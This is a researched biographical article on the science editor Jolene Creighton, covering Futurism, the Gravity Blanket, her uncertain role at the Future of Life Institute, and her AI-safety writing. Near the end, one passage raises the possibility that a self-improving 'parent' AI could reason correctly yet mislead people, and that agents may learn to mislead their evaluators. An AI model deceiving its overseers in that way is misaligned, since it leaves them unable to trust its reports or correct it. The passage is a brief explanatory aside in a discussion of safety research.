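# Jolene Creighton: Career at Futurism and Work for the Future of Life Institute

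## Her career at Futurism and other science and technology publications

Jolene Creighton is an American science editor, media executive and consultant. She was the founding editor-in-chief of Futurism, a New York news site about science and technology. She has also written for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded FLI in 2014. It makes grants, educates the public and advocates for its positions with governments and the United Nations.

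### Teaching and From Quarks to Quasars

Keuka College's *Founding Futurism* (2017), a profile of Creighton for the New York college's alumni, is the fullest account of her early career. She graduated from Keuka in 2008 with a degree in English literature and an emphasis on creative writing, then took a master's in the same subject at the College at Brockport, part of the State University of New York. She began a doctorate at the University of Southern Mississippi on how individuals and organisations communicate science, and taught courses there on digital media and the rhetoric of science. In April 2017 she still had to complete and defend her dissertation, and she told Keuka that a few years of practical experience seemed more valuable than a strictly academic view of the subject.

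Biographical notes about her are imprecise about some details of this period. Finding Genius Podcast, which published an interview with her in October 2018, credited her with more than two dozen university courses, while Creighton claims "over a dozen" on her website. The podcast's notes also describe her master's thesis as a study of digital communication and viral storytelling, but the thesis she submitted at Brockport in April 2011 is titled *Pity Those Who Live Without Love: The Function of Love in Harry Potter*. Somebody probably confused it with her doctoral research, which concerned digital media.

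In 2012 she co-founded From Quarks to Quasars, a science page meant to promote scientific literacy. It drew more than 1.4 million Facebook followers in its first year, according to Keuka College. She also freelanced, writing a piece on dark matter for the *Hattiesburg American*, a Mississippi newspaper, in 2014.

From Quarks to Quasars became part of Futurism in 2015. Keuka College called this a merger. Interesting Engineering, a technology site that hired Creighton five years later, called it an acquisition in a press release. Neither gave a price or said exactly what the deal included.

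### Editor-in-chief of Futurism

Creighton left university teaching in 2015 and became Futurism's first editor-in-chief. Interesting Engineering wrote that she had also co-founded the publication. But Singularity University (2019), a Californian training company that later bought Futurism, named Futurism's chief executive, Alex Klokus, as its founder, and other accounts add Jordan Lejuwaan as his co-founder. "Co-founder" is therefore harder to support than "founding editor-in-chief", which is fair given how early she joined.

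It is unclear when Futurism began. Recurrent, the media group that acquired the site in 2021, dated Futurism's founding to 2014. Futurism's *About Us* traces the company to an infographic on a Reddit forum and a 2017 grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism. Futurism was publishing before 2017, however. By April of that year, it had been running articles for two years and had a team of about 70 writers and designers.

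Part of Creighton's job was building that team, and she drew on people she already knew. Sarah Marquart, another Keuka graduate, had met her at an alumni event and begun writing for From Quarks to Quasars. Marquart rose from writer to managing editor within two years at Futurism. She recommended Patrick Caughill, also from Keuka, who became an associate editor. They oversaw coverage of topics including deforestation, climate change, genome editing and AI, with headlines such as "Are We Already Living in the Age of Cyborg?"

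Futurism was also expanding beyond news. In early 2017 it was setting up a studio for longer videos, including one on the New Jersey vertical farm AeroFarms, and was in talks about a television show. It sponsored that April's March for Science in Washington and was working with FLI on keeping AI beneficial. Keuka College listed these as the company's projects without saying which of them Creighton ran, so her exact duties beyond the newsroom are unclear. She also wrote two articles that NBC published in the summer of 2017, one on Buzz Aldrin's hopes for people on Mars and one on whether re-engineering the Earth could reduce the threat from hurricanes.

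Futurism had a large audience, though the published figures measure different things. Keuka College reported that, as of April 2017, the site had 20 million readers and 100 million video views a month, and over 4.5 million Facebook followers. The college gave no source, but the figures presumably came from Futurism. Later that year, Forbes reported that the site had a little over three million unique visitors a month and 140 million monthly views of its media content. The 20 million may include people who saw Futurism's posts on Facebook but never opened the site, though this is a guess based on the size of the gap.

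At the time of the 2019 sale, Singularity University said Futurism had 10 million readers but did not say over what period. Some of the apparent fall may reflect a change of strategy. Futurism's *Special Announcement*, a notice to readers about the sale, says the staff had spent the previous year moving away from social media platforms and bringing people directly to the site.

Interesting Engineering's December 2020 release gives a much larger figure, a "collective readership of 165 million" for From Quarks to Quasars and Futurism together. It also gives no period. The figure could be a total over several years, or a sum across platforms that counts the same person more than once. Comparing it directly with the monthly figure of 20 million from 2017 would imply an eightfold rise that no other figure supports.

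### The Gravity Blanket

Futurism started selling blankets because it wanted to earn more from its existing audience. Publishers that make money from shopping mostly rely on affiliate commerce, in which they link to other companies' goods and take a commission when a reader buys. Mike Grillo, president of Futurism's products arm, explained in Digiday's *After selling $15 million of gravity blankets (really)*, a May 2018 trade-press report, that commissions only add up at enormous volume. Futurism already had the readers, so it thought, "Why don't we try to sell them stuff directly?" Developing a product costs more and is riskier, but it brings a much higher return on each sale.

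Futurism chose the weighted blanket after looking for something in "wellness" that it could make more stylish or more functional, Grillo told Jia Tolentino (2018) in *The Seductive Confinement of a Weighted Blanket in an Anxious Time*, for the *New Yorker*. Therapists had used heavy blankets for decades, including to calm children with developmental disorders, but the ones on sale looked clinical and had no duvet cover. Futurism put a soft grey-blue cover on its version and offered it in weights of 15, 20 and 25 pounds. The company had no experience making physical goods. According to Core77's *Gravity Eye Mask*, it worked with an outside firm, Doris Dev, which improved the design, found manufacturers and set up online sales after the launch.

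The Gravity Blanket launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in April 2017 with a goal of $21,500. The campaign raised $150,000 on its first day. Gravity then bought advertising, and the total passed $2 million within two weeks. The campaign closed in May at $4,729,263, about 220 times the goal.

Some of the early marketing went beyond the evidence. The campaign page said the blankets could treat insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. After the health news site STAT reported that the research was thin, the company, whose main business was science news, deleted the word "treat" and then the whole section. Kickstarter told STAT that it had asked for the change under its rules on health claims.

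By May 2018 Futurism had sold 65,000 blankets, helped by a feature on *Good Morning America*, and had set up an eight-person team to develop more products. According to Digiday, the team based product ideas on topics that had done well editorially, especially in Facebook videos, and tested them on loyal readers in a private Facebook group and on the most active newsletter subscribers. It estimated the cost of winning each customer. If the estimate was favourable, it made a few prototypes and put up a web page to see whether people would leave an email address. One result was the Crypto Candle, which melts to reveal a coin that the owner can redeem for bitcoin. The newsroom became involved at the end, usually with a written announcement and some video, though Grillo insisted that the product and editorial sides operated independently.

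Creighton's role is less well documented than the blanket itself. In *Gravity Products Launch*, a page of her online portfolio, Creighton says she co-founded Gravity Products and was Brand Director for its first product line. Interesting Engineering also credited her with co-founding the company and launching the blanket. At the time, however, Tolentino called John Fiorentino the company's founder, Crowdfund Insider's *Goodbye Restless Nights* said he launched the campaign, and Time described Grillo as a co-founder. Neither Tolentino nor Digiday mentioned Creighton.

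None of this refutes her account, since a company can have several founders and launch coverage tends to focus on whoever appears in the promotional video. But the only support for her role is her own word and a later employer's press release. If her account is right, Futurism's editor-in-chief was also managing the brand of its main product in 2017, a year before Grillo spoke of keeping the two sides separate.

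### The sale of Futurism and her departure

Singularity University announced on 14 March 2019 that it had bought Futurism. Despite its name, Singularity University is a business, which Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded in 2008 to sell training, events and advice about new technology. The deal covered the news site, an advertising studio and a film and video studio, but not Gravity Products, which became a separate company. Win Brands Group, a holding company for consumer brands, bought Gravity Products in 2021.

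Singularity University was interested in Futurism's advertising studio as well as its journalism. According to Digiday's *Gravity blanket seller Futurism acquired by Singularity University*, the studio had become Futurism's largest source of revenue once the blanket business was gone, and Singularity University could now sell the studio's services to its own corporate clients. It also hoped to eventually make Futurism a publishing platform for the experts in its network. Neither side disclosed the price, but Futurism's staff told readers that nobody had got "crazy-rich".

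Creighton had probably left Futurism by March 2019, though no source gives the date of her departure. Finding Genius Podcast still presented her as editor-in-chief in October 2018, but she was not among the four people who signed Futurism's notice about the sale five months later. The signers included Marquart, by then director of strategic operations, and Foster Kamer, the director of content. An undated contributor page, Mental Floss' *Foster Kamer*, lists Kamer as Futurism's editor-in-chief, so he took over her title at some point.

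An editor-in-chief would normally sign a letter to readers about a change of owner, so the best explanation is that Creighton left between October 2018 and March 2019, though she could have been on leave or in another post at the company. FLI published an article under her name in February 2019, but she had written for outside outlets while running Futurism, so the article doesn't show whether she had left. The only certainty is that she had left by December 2020, when she had a new employer.

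### Interesting Engineering, nft now and consulting

Interesting Engineering, a digital publication covering engineering, energy, aerospace, AI and consumer gadgets, announced Creighton as editor-in-chief on 2 December 2020. Hüseyin Kılıç had founded the publication in 2011. Creighton said she wanted to expand its original, investigative pieces. The release described her as a "Science Journalist and Editorial Director" but did not link the second title to any organisation. It mentioned the Future of Life Institute only in a list of places that had published her work, along with NBC, Business Insider and the World Economic Forum. It also mentioned her eBooks on future technologies, written for government agencies.

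In 2022 she moved to nft now as executive editor. The publication covered non-fungible tokens (NFTs) and the business around them. NFTs are blockchain-based certificates of ownership for digital items such as artworks.

By November 2026 Creighton was consulting for science and technology companies and leading communications for the National Speleological Society, an American organisation for people who explore and study caves. Her website advertises commercial results, including editorial products that earned $1 million in a week and consumer products with annual sales of more than $26 million, but does not name the products. The second figure most likely refers to Gravity, but the *Wall Street Journal* put that company's 2020 revenue at $22 million, so the larger sum must be from another year or include something else.

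She is also running From Quarks to Quasars again, and says it now reaches 2.5 million people. No source explains how she got it back, and Creighton describes it only as "a science page I started years ago". Singularity University did not list the page among the businesses it bought in 2019, so Futurism may have let it go before the sale, or it may have passed to the new owner without mention. The 2015 deal may also never have covered the Facebook page itself.

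## Whether she was editorial director of the Future of Life Institute

Creighton was probably an outside writer for FLI, not its editorial director. FLI published at least six articles under her name between July 2018 and December 2019, but no known staff list, FLI publication or biography of her shows her holding a position there. Kirsten Gronlund is the only person known to have held the title of editorial director at FLI in those years.

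Creighton could plausibly have had the job, though. When Interesting Engineering hired her in December 2020, it called her an "Editorial Director" without naming an employer. She had probably left Futurism before March 2019, and no source names an employer for her between the two publications. FLI was publishing her work during part of that gap. If she joined its staff after leaving Futurism, that would explain both the gap and the title.

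She may instead have written for FLI as an outside contributor, as she had for NBC. Futurism was already working with FLI in early 2017, which would have given her an easy introduction.

### Her articles for FLI

Creighton's earliest known article for FLI is *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018), an interview with the AI researcher Bart Selman that FLI published on 27 July 2018. She was still at Futurism then, and Finding Genius Podcast introduced her as Futurism's editor-in-chief more than two months later. A second interview, *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), followed in December.

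Three more of Creighton's articles appeared in early 2019. *The Breakdown of the INF*, on the collapse of a nuclear arms treaty, came out on 5 February. *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (19 March) and *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (21 March) are a two-part interview with Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Her next known article, *Gene Drives*, came out on 5 December and is about a technique for spreading a chosen gene through a whole species.

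Of these, the treaty article is the best evidence of a close relationship. FLI published it four days after the United States announced it was suspending the treaty, so Creighton was covering breaking news on a politically sensitive subject. She interviewed policy experts, and one of them, the Stanford professor emeritus Martin Hellman, sent his comments in "an emailed statement to the Future of Life Institute", so she was gathering material in FLI's name. Either a staff editor or a freelance reporter would do that, since freelancers normally tell sources which publication an article is for.

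The bylines don't help distinguish the two. FLI printed Creighton's name with no job title or author note, and it did the same for its own staff. Tucker Davey, for example, was a member of FLI's core team, its name for its regular working members. He interviewed another AI researcher for the site that October in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), and his byline has the same form as Creighton's.

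Author credits on FLI's site also don't reliably show who did what. Gronlund said in December 2019 that she wrote the newsletter, but the site credits that month's issue, *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (2020), to Revathi Kumar. The two may have shared the work, or the site may sometimes credit whoever uploaded a page. There is little reason to doubt that Creighton wrote the articles under her name, and the text of the gene-drive article begins with "By Jolene Creighton", but a credit on the site can't establish what post she held.

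### The 2020 press release

Interesting Engineering paired the title "Editorial Director" with "10+ years' experience in digital publishing". The release came out in 2020, so that experience began by 2010, at least four years before FLI existed. The title therefore reads more like a description of her profession than the name of her last job. The company also said that she had co-founded and launched Futurism but did not mention that she had been its editor-in-chief, so "Editorial Director" may have been a loose term for her work there.

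The release mentions FLI only in the last sentence of its biographical paragraph, in a list of outlets that had published her. The list omits Futurism and From Quarks to Quasars, the two publications she had run, so it appears to cover only outlets where she was a guest contributor. FLI's inclusion therefore counts against her having held a staff post there.

Interesting Engineering's press release about its new editor mentions the Gravity Blanket, Creighton's university teaching and her eBooks for government agencies, but not the job of editorial director at the Future of Life Institute. If she had recently held that job at a well-known nonprofit, the company would have had good reason to include it. However, the release also omits her title at Futurism, so it was clearly not a complete résumé.

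### FLI's staff lists

In February 2019 FLI issued its annual report for 2018, *Making a Difference*. The report listed a core team of six that did not include Creighton: Ariel Conn, Jessica Cussins, Tucker Davey, Richard Mallah, Lucas Perry and David Stanley.

The core team listed in the report does not include everybody who worked on FLI's publications. It omits Revathi Kumar, whom FLI's website credits with the December 2018 newsletter, and Gronlund, whom the site credits with pages dated from December 2018 onwards, including one for FLI's January 2019 conference. Creighton could therefore have been working for FLI at the time and been left off, especially if her job was part-time or new. But the report makes it unlikely that she was a senior member of staff when FLI compiled it.

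Many of the March 2019 pages credited to Gronlund are profiles of individual women, such as the disarmament campaigner Susi Snyder, and probably belong to Women for the Future, a campaign that FLI ran that month. If the credits are right, Gronlund was already building parts of the website in the same weeks that FLI published Creighton's treaty article and her interviews with Ramana Kumar. FLI's archive gives no job title for Gronlund, so she may have held a more junior post, but she was doing some of the work that she later described as the editorial director's.

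*FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (Revathi Kumar, 2019) is less useful. It describes what seven people at FLI did in 2018, from talks at the World Economic Forum to testimony before a California senate committee. Creighton is absent, but so are Davey and Stanley, who were both in the core team. The summary mostly covers conferences, talks and meetings, so somebody who spent the year editing articles would have had little to put in it.

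Creighton does not appear among the participants in FLI's January 2019 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) either. This is weak evidence, because FLI had invited AI researchers and other experts to Puerto Rico and had no need to bring every editor. The participant biographies from the Future of Life Institute (2019) better indicate who ran its communications, since they give Conn's title as Director of Media and Outreach. Conn also produced a monthly podcast and had addressed a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons for FLI in 2018. An editorial director could have worked under her, but there is no sign that FLI had such a position at the time.

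Creighton might also have been a volunteer, since FLI relied on volunteers for its translations and some of its writing. However, she isn't among the several volunteers thanked by name in the annual report, or on the FLI website's list, *Past volunteers*. That list may be incomplete, because it also omits Na Li, FLI's volunteer of the year for 2018. If Creighton was a contributor, she was most likely a paid freelancer, though no source mentions payment.

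### Gronlund's account of the job

On 28 December 2019, FLI published a podcast episode introducing its team, *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, in which ten people described their roles. Gronlund gave her title as Editorial Director and said of the job, "Basically, I run the website."

The duties she listed also included writing new material, managing other people's writing, helping to produce the podcasts, and handling the newsletter and social media. She was trying to get more long articles written and was putting together a reading list on AI, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. More generally, she had to decide what was most important for FLI to communicate about its work and how, which meant trying out different formats and messages.

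Gronlund was describing her own work at the end of 2019. Her description isn't evidence of what Creighton did, and the job may have been different before Gronlund held it. Other people at FLI also worked on communications by then. Davey had spent the previous few months on how FLI should talk about advanced AI, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, one of the founders, was focusing on the website and outreach. Perry hosted podcasts and Ian Rusconi edited them.

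Creighton didn't speak in the episode, but this proves little about her role. Conn and Mallah didn't introduce themselves either, even though Conn had interviewed more than 30 climate experts for an FLI podcast series that year.

Gronlund almost certainly mentioned Creighton's work in the episode. While explaining that she was getting long articles written, Gronlund said that "we just came out with one about CRISPR and gene drives". FLI had published Creighton's long article on gene drives that use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on 5 December, a little over three weeks before the episode. In that month's newsletter, Revathi Kumar listed the article and the podcast among FLI's highlights, and no other piece on the subject.

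If so, somebody else was FLI's editorial director when Creighton was writing for it, and was managing the programme that included her article. This is the best single piece of evidence that she was a contributor, but it applies only to late 2019. She could have held the title earlier that year, handed over to Gronlund and gone on writing for her, although nothing suggests this.

### When she could have held the post

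The dates leave little time in which Creighton could have been appointed editorial director. She was apparently still editor-in-chief of Futurism until at least October 2018, and it is hard to imagine her holding a second senior editorial job at the same time. The following winter, FLI's core team did not include her, and Conn was in charge of media and outreach. By late December 2019, Gronlund was editorial director.

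That leaves most of 2019 and most of 2020. No FLI article by Creighton is known between 21 March and 5 December 2019. An editorial director busy managing other people's work could leave such a gap, but so could a freelancer with no commissions, and Gronlund was already active on the website when it began.

An appointment in 2020 would fit Interesting Engineering's wording better, because the title would have been recent when the company used it. But Gronlund would have had to leave the post first, and there is no evidence of when she did. There is also no known FLI article by Creighton from 2020. The science news site ScienceAlert published an article by her that May, which suggests that she was still writing for several outlets. It would also be stranger for her new employer to mention FLI only as a place that had published her if she had held the job so recently.

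Creighton doesn't claim an FLI post on the front page of her website. That is almost no evidence that she didn't hold one, because the page also leaves out Interesting Engineering and nft now, and she certainly worked for both. She writes that she has worked with "AI, e-learning, and event companies", which could loosely include FLI but is an odd way to describe a nonprofit. She refers readers to LinkedIn for her full résumé. An FLI entry there would show that she claims the post and when she says she held it.

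Only FLI could confirm that she held the post. Its 2019 annual report and dated copies of its staff page from 2019 and 2020 should show who was on the team after the February 2019 list. FLI might also have announced a new editorial director in its newsletters from those years, since it used the December 2019 issue to welcome the astronomer Sandra Faber to its scientific advisory board.

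## Her articles on AI safety and the views expressed in them

Creighton's articles on AI safety mostly explain other people's research. When she gives her own views, she treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival and argues for preparing early, but she doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Her known articles on the subject date from 2018 and 2019, and the most alarming appeared in Futurism rather than on FLI's site.

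### The Futurism article on OpenAI

In March 2018, while she was editor-in-chief of Futurism, Creighton wrote *OpenAI Wants to Make Safe AI, but That May Be an Impossible Task*, with the subheading "There may be no way to protect ourselves from AI." She argued that true AI was coming and could transform people's lives within a decade. She wrote that OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, was as well placed as anyone to make it safe, but even its experts did not know where to begin.

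Creighton's evidence was a conversation in Dubai with Michael Page, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, whose job was to study the long-term policy implications of advanced AI. When she asked what that meant in practice, he answered, "I'm still trying to figure that out." He was looking for choices that might leave the world stuck in a bad position later. He thought the effort could fail because the future might be too uncertain to plan for, or because people might foresee a problem while the technology was still too immature for them to do much about it.

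This is weak support for the headline. Page was talking about what policy experts could usefully do in 2018. He did not say that nobody could build safe AI, which is largely a technical question, and Creighton quoted none of OpenAI's technical researchers. He also hoped to have an answer within a year, and to see thousands of people thinking about the problem within five years. The word "may" keeps the headline from being false, but the headline still presents one adviser's uncertainty about his own work as doubt about the whole effort to build safe AI. Creighton may not have written the headline, though as editor-in-chief she could presumably have changed it.

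Some of the strongest claims in the text are also hers rather than Page's. She called AI one of the greatest threats humanity will ever face. She also wrote that the "great minds" working on its safety and regulation "have little clue what they're doing", while Page had admitted only that he lacked answers about policy.

### Her articles for FLI

FLI published at least nine articles by Creighton, six of them about AI.

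| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2018 | Interview with Bart Selman on machine reasoning |
| 30 August 2018 | Research on how to govern AI |
| September 2018 | Interview with Thomas Dietterich on AI in unfamiliar situations |
| 23 October 2018 | The US plan to leave the INF nuclear treaty |
| 13 December 2018 | Interview with André Platzer on proving that machines are safe |
| 5 February 2019 | The suspension of the INF treaty |
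| 19 March 2019 | Interview with Ramana Kumar on self-improving AI, part 1 |
| 21 March 2019 | Interview with Ramana Kumar, part 2 |
| 5 December 2019 | Gene drives |

The Dietterich interview is the only one with a doubtful byline. Its text appears in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a profile that FLI's site credits to Revathi Kumar (2016), but FLI's September 2018 newsletter lists Creighton as the author. Other newsletters could list more of her articles.

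Much of this work publicised research that FLI was funding. The Selman, Dietterich and governance articles each end with a note placing them in a series on FLI's AI safety grants, which were funded by donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. FLI had also backed Ramana Kumar, whose profile, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016), lists a recommended grant of $36,750, but Creighton's interviews with him carry no such note. Her interviewees generally describe their own projects, and no outside expert assesses them. Platzer, for example, calls his team's software a "gigantic, quantum leap" in reliability, and nobody else comments.

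Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was working on how AI systems handle unfamiliar objects. Developers usually train a classifier on a fixed list of categories, so it assigns every new object to one of them, even if none fits. Dietterich's team instead gave each object an anomaly score and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. In response to the alarm, a self-driving car might slow down and pull over.

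Setting the threshold is the hard part, because nobody has labelled examples of every unfamiliar object. The team used an unlabelled sample, such as data from cars on ordinary roads, and an estimate of how much of it was unfamiliar. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 objects, of which an estimated 100 are unfamiliar. If 30% of familiar objects score below the threshold, about 270 of the 900 familiar ones should fall below it. If 271 objects do, about one of them is unfamiliar, so the alarm misses that one and catches the other 99%. The method can guarantee the chosen detection rate, with high probability, as long as the estimated share of unfamiliar objects is not too low.

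Dietterich thought the big danger with AI, as with any software, was that people would build the wrong system and it would do the wrong thing. In his view, even HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had only done what its programming required.

Platzer, at Carnegie Mellon University, was trying to prove that the software controlling cars and aircraft is safe. His team's program, KeYmaera X, helps users prove that a controller behaves correctly under a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. The correctness of its results depends on about 2,000 lines of code, down from some 66,000 in the previous version, so people can check that code much more thoroughly. But a proof applies only if the model matches reality. If a car's model has the vehicle ahead speeding up when it is slowing down, the proof no longer applies. Platzer therefore planned to give systems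 several models of the world to switch between.

In *Governing AI*, Creighton (2018) described a research programme co-directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The programme studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, including China's AI strategy and the role of private firms. Jade Leung, one of its researchers, told Creighton that the team did not yet have robust policy recommendations for the near term. Page had said much the same about his own work five months earlier, yet Creighton now wrote that the landscape "looks promising". The difference in tone is probably due partly to the outlet, since Futurism was competing for readers and FLI was describing work it supported.

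Her two articles on the INF treaty, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, are not about AI. Creighton (2018), in *Trump to Pull US Out of Nuclear Treaty*, called concerns about Russian violations valid but reported experts' warnings that leaving the treaty would lead to an arms race. In February 2019, Creighton reported that none of the US-based experts she interviewed disputed the Russian violations, though many also blamed the United States for not doing more to save the treaty.

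### Ramana Kumar on self-improving AI

The two interviews with Kumar are Creighton's most technical work on AI. In the first, she began with the limits of AI in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaGo could play Go and essentially nothing else. Its AlphaZero had also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, but could not easily apply its skill to other kinds of problems. AGI, by contrast, would handle a broad range of problems, including ones its designers did not plan for.

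Kumar distinguished ordinary training from true self-improvement. Training makes a system better at a task, but the system can't fundamentally change its own design, so a person has to supply new code or a new training algorithm. A truly self-improving system would make such changes itself. If each change also made it better at finding further ones, the result would be recursive self-improvement, which Kumar considered one of the more plausible routes to AGI.

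Kumar said this required assuming that highly competent agents can exist and that a series of small improvements can lead to them. Creighton went further and wrote that the process would quickly produce exponential growth in intelligence. Kumar's assumptions don't imply any particular speed. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case progress could slow even as the system became smarter.

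Kumar also thought people might build AGI in other ways, such as by running existing methods on faster hardware, improving learning algorithms or copying a human brain in software. The resulting agents could still improve themselves, presumably because an agent that could do most intellectual work could also do AI research. Creighton called recursive self-improvement an "innate characteristic" of AGI, which is a stronger claim than Kumar's because an agent may be able to redesign itself but never do so.

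The interview's description of AI is out of date. AI developers now use their own models to write code and help with research. This falls between Kumar's two categories, since AI helps build its successors but does not necessarily redesign itself without human help.

If a system can change itself, people need to know that the changes are safe, including those nobody has foreseen. Kumar considered two simple remedies and rejected both. The first was to restrict AI systems' ability to build other AI systems. He said he did not want to make self-improvement safe by forbidding it. He was stating his goal more than arguing that a ban would fail, and anyone who cared more about the danger than the benefits could reasonably prefer the ban.

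The second remedy was to allow only approved kinds of change, such as software updates or extra memory. Kumar thought that telling safe changes from unsafe ones was extremely difficult, and that anyone who understood self-improvement well enough to block even one kind of change could probably solve the whole problem. This objection is stronger, and it also counts against a ban, because enforcing a ban means recognising the forbidden changes, and a software update that looks routine could make a system much more capable.

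Kumar also objected that approved changes would avoid the problem he most wanted to solve. He wanted an agent to be able to build a successor so capable that people could not directly judge its safety in advance. People would have to rely partly on the first agent, the "parent", to reason correctly about its "child".

Correct reasoning may not be enough, since a parent could reach the right conclusion and still mislead people about it. In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) investigated lying in language models because of a related concern that self-improving agents may learn to mislead their evaluators.

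### Why an agent cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy

In the second interview, Kumar explained why a parent's trust in its child is hard to justify even if both are honest. He called an agent "safe" if it reliably does what it is supposed to do, whatever that is. This definition lets researchers work on the problem without first settling ethical questions.

Kumar's project concerned agents that justify their actions with formal proofs. A child agent may use its parent's proof system or an extension of it. The aim is for the parent to prove, before relying on the child, that whatever the child proves safe really is safe.

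The obstacle is the second incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A system of proof is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This matters because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that any action is safe.

Suppose the parent and child use the same system, and the parent has proved that opening a certain valve is unsafe. Suppose the parent has also proved the general guarantee that whatever the child proves safe is safe. It can then reason as follows:

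1. If the child could prove that opening the valve is safe, opening it would be safe.
2. Opening the valve is not safe.
3. Therefore, the child cannot prove that opening the valve is safe.
4. If the system were inconsistent, the child could prove it, because an inconsistent system can prove anything.
5. Therefore, the system is consistent.

The parent has now used the system to prove the system's own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, and an inconsistent system's proofs can't be trusted. A parent that uses a consistent system therefore can't have the general guarantee.

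Löb's theorem, a related result that Creighton did not mention, rules out a weaker guarantee, in which the parent proves only that the child would be right about one particular action. The theorem implies that the parent can prove "if the child proves this action safe, it is safe" only when the parent can already prove that the action is safe, so it would have to do the work it was meant to delegate.

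Creighton summed up the difficulty as an AI system being unable to use its own reasoning to determine whether that reasoning is good. This is too broad, because the theorem only limits what a system can formally prove about itself. An agent could still collect evidence that its methods work, as people do. It could also prove that a weaker system is consistent, but then each child would have to use a weaker system than its parent, and after enough generations the descendants could prove very little.

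Kumar's team studied a partial solution called model polymorphism. The agent proves that an action is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, rather than for all future use, and the proof system has no access to the number. The team tried to implement this in Botworld, a simulated world of programmable robots, using software that helps people construct and check formal proofs. The work was much larger than expected. Kumar said they had built a lot of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a proof and a prototype agent would require, which suggests that they had finished neither.

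Kumar also mentioned logical inductors as a possible solution. These assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

Kumar's explanation of Gödel's theorem, as quoted in the interview, is almost identical to a passage in the grant abstract that Revathi Kumar posted in 2016, before the interview. When Creighton describes the shortcomings of existing software, her narration also closely follows the grant summary. A sentence outside quotation marks in her FLI articles may therefore be the researcher's view, even when she doesn't attribute it.

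### Creighton's own views

Of her FLI articles, Creighton expressed her clearest opinion in the one on governance, arguing that "we must significantly invest in AI strategy research" because nobody could predict when advanced AI would arrive. She did not attribute this view to Leung or Dafoe, though both wanted more people in the field.

She also raised existential danger in interviews where the interviewees, as quoted, did not. Creighton opened the Platzer interview by saying that AI could pose "existential challenges", but Platzer talked about cars and software. In her interview with Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, she wrote that superhuman AI could pose an existential threat. Selman's quoted remarks are about what machines can do and when. He expected them to still be "very much lacking in understanding" in ten years, and to have a young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty.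 Creighton presented this as a forecast that "in rather short order" machines' intellectual abilities would "vastly outpace our own".

These passages are some evidence that she took the danger seriously. They are also what one would expect from anybody writing for FLI.

She apparently sounded more relaxed in her October 2018 interview with Finding Genius Podcast. According to the podcast's written summary, she called the worst-case scenarios that critics of technology publicise "typically absurd and unrealistic", with little or no chance of coming true, and wanted several bodies to monitor the development and release of new technology. The summary doesn't quote her directly on either point and misdescribes her master's thesis, so its exact wording deserves little weight. The remark about worst-case scenarios concerned technology in general, in a conversation that covered self-driving cars,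 vaccines and China's social credit systems, so she may not have been thinking of advanced AI.

Her podcast remark does not clearly conflict with her FLI articles. She explained Kumar's concern without necessarily sharing it, and in her own voice she wrote only that AI *could* threaten humanity. She may have thought a disaster unlikely but still worth preparing for. Her Futurism article is harder to reconcile with the remark, because a warning that there may be no way to protect ourselves from AI is the kind of publicised worst case she reportedly dismissed seven months later. She could have changed her mind or made an exception for AI, but the simplest explanation is that neither a dramatic headline nor a paraphrased podcast answer is a careful statement of what she believed.

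Creighton has made no known public statement about AI risk since the Kumar interviews, although she went on to run Interesting Engineering, which covers AI.
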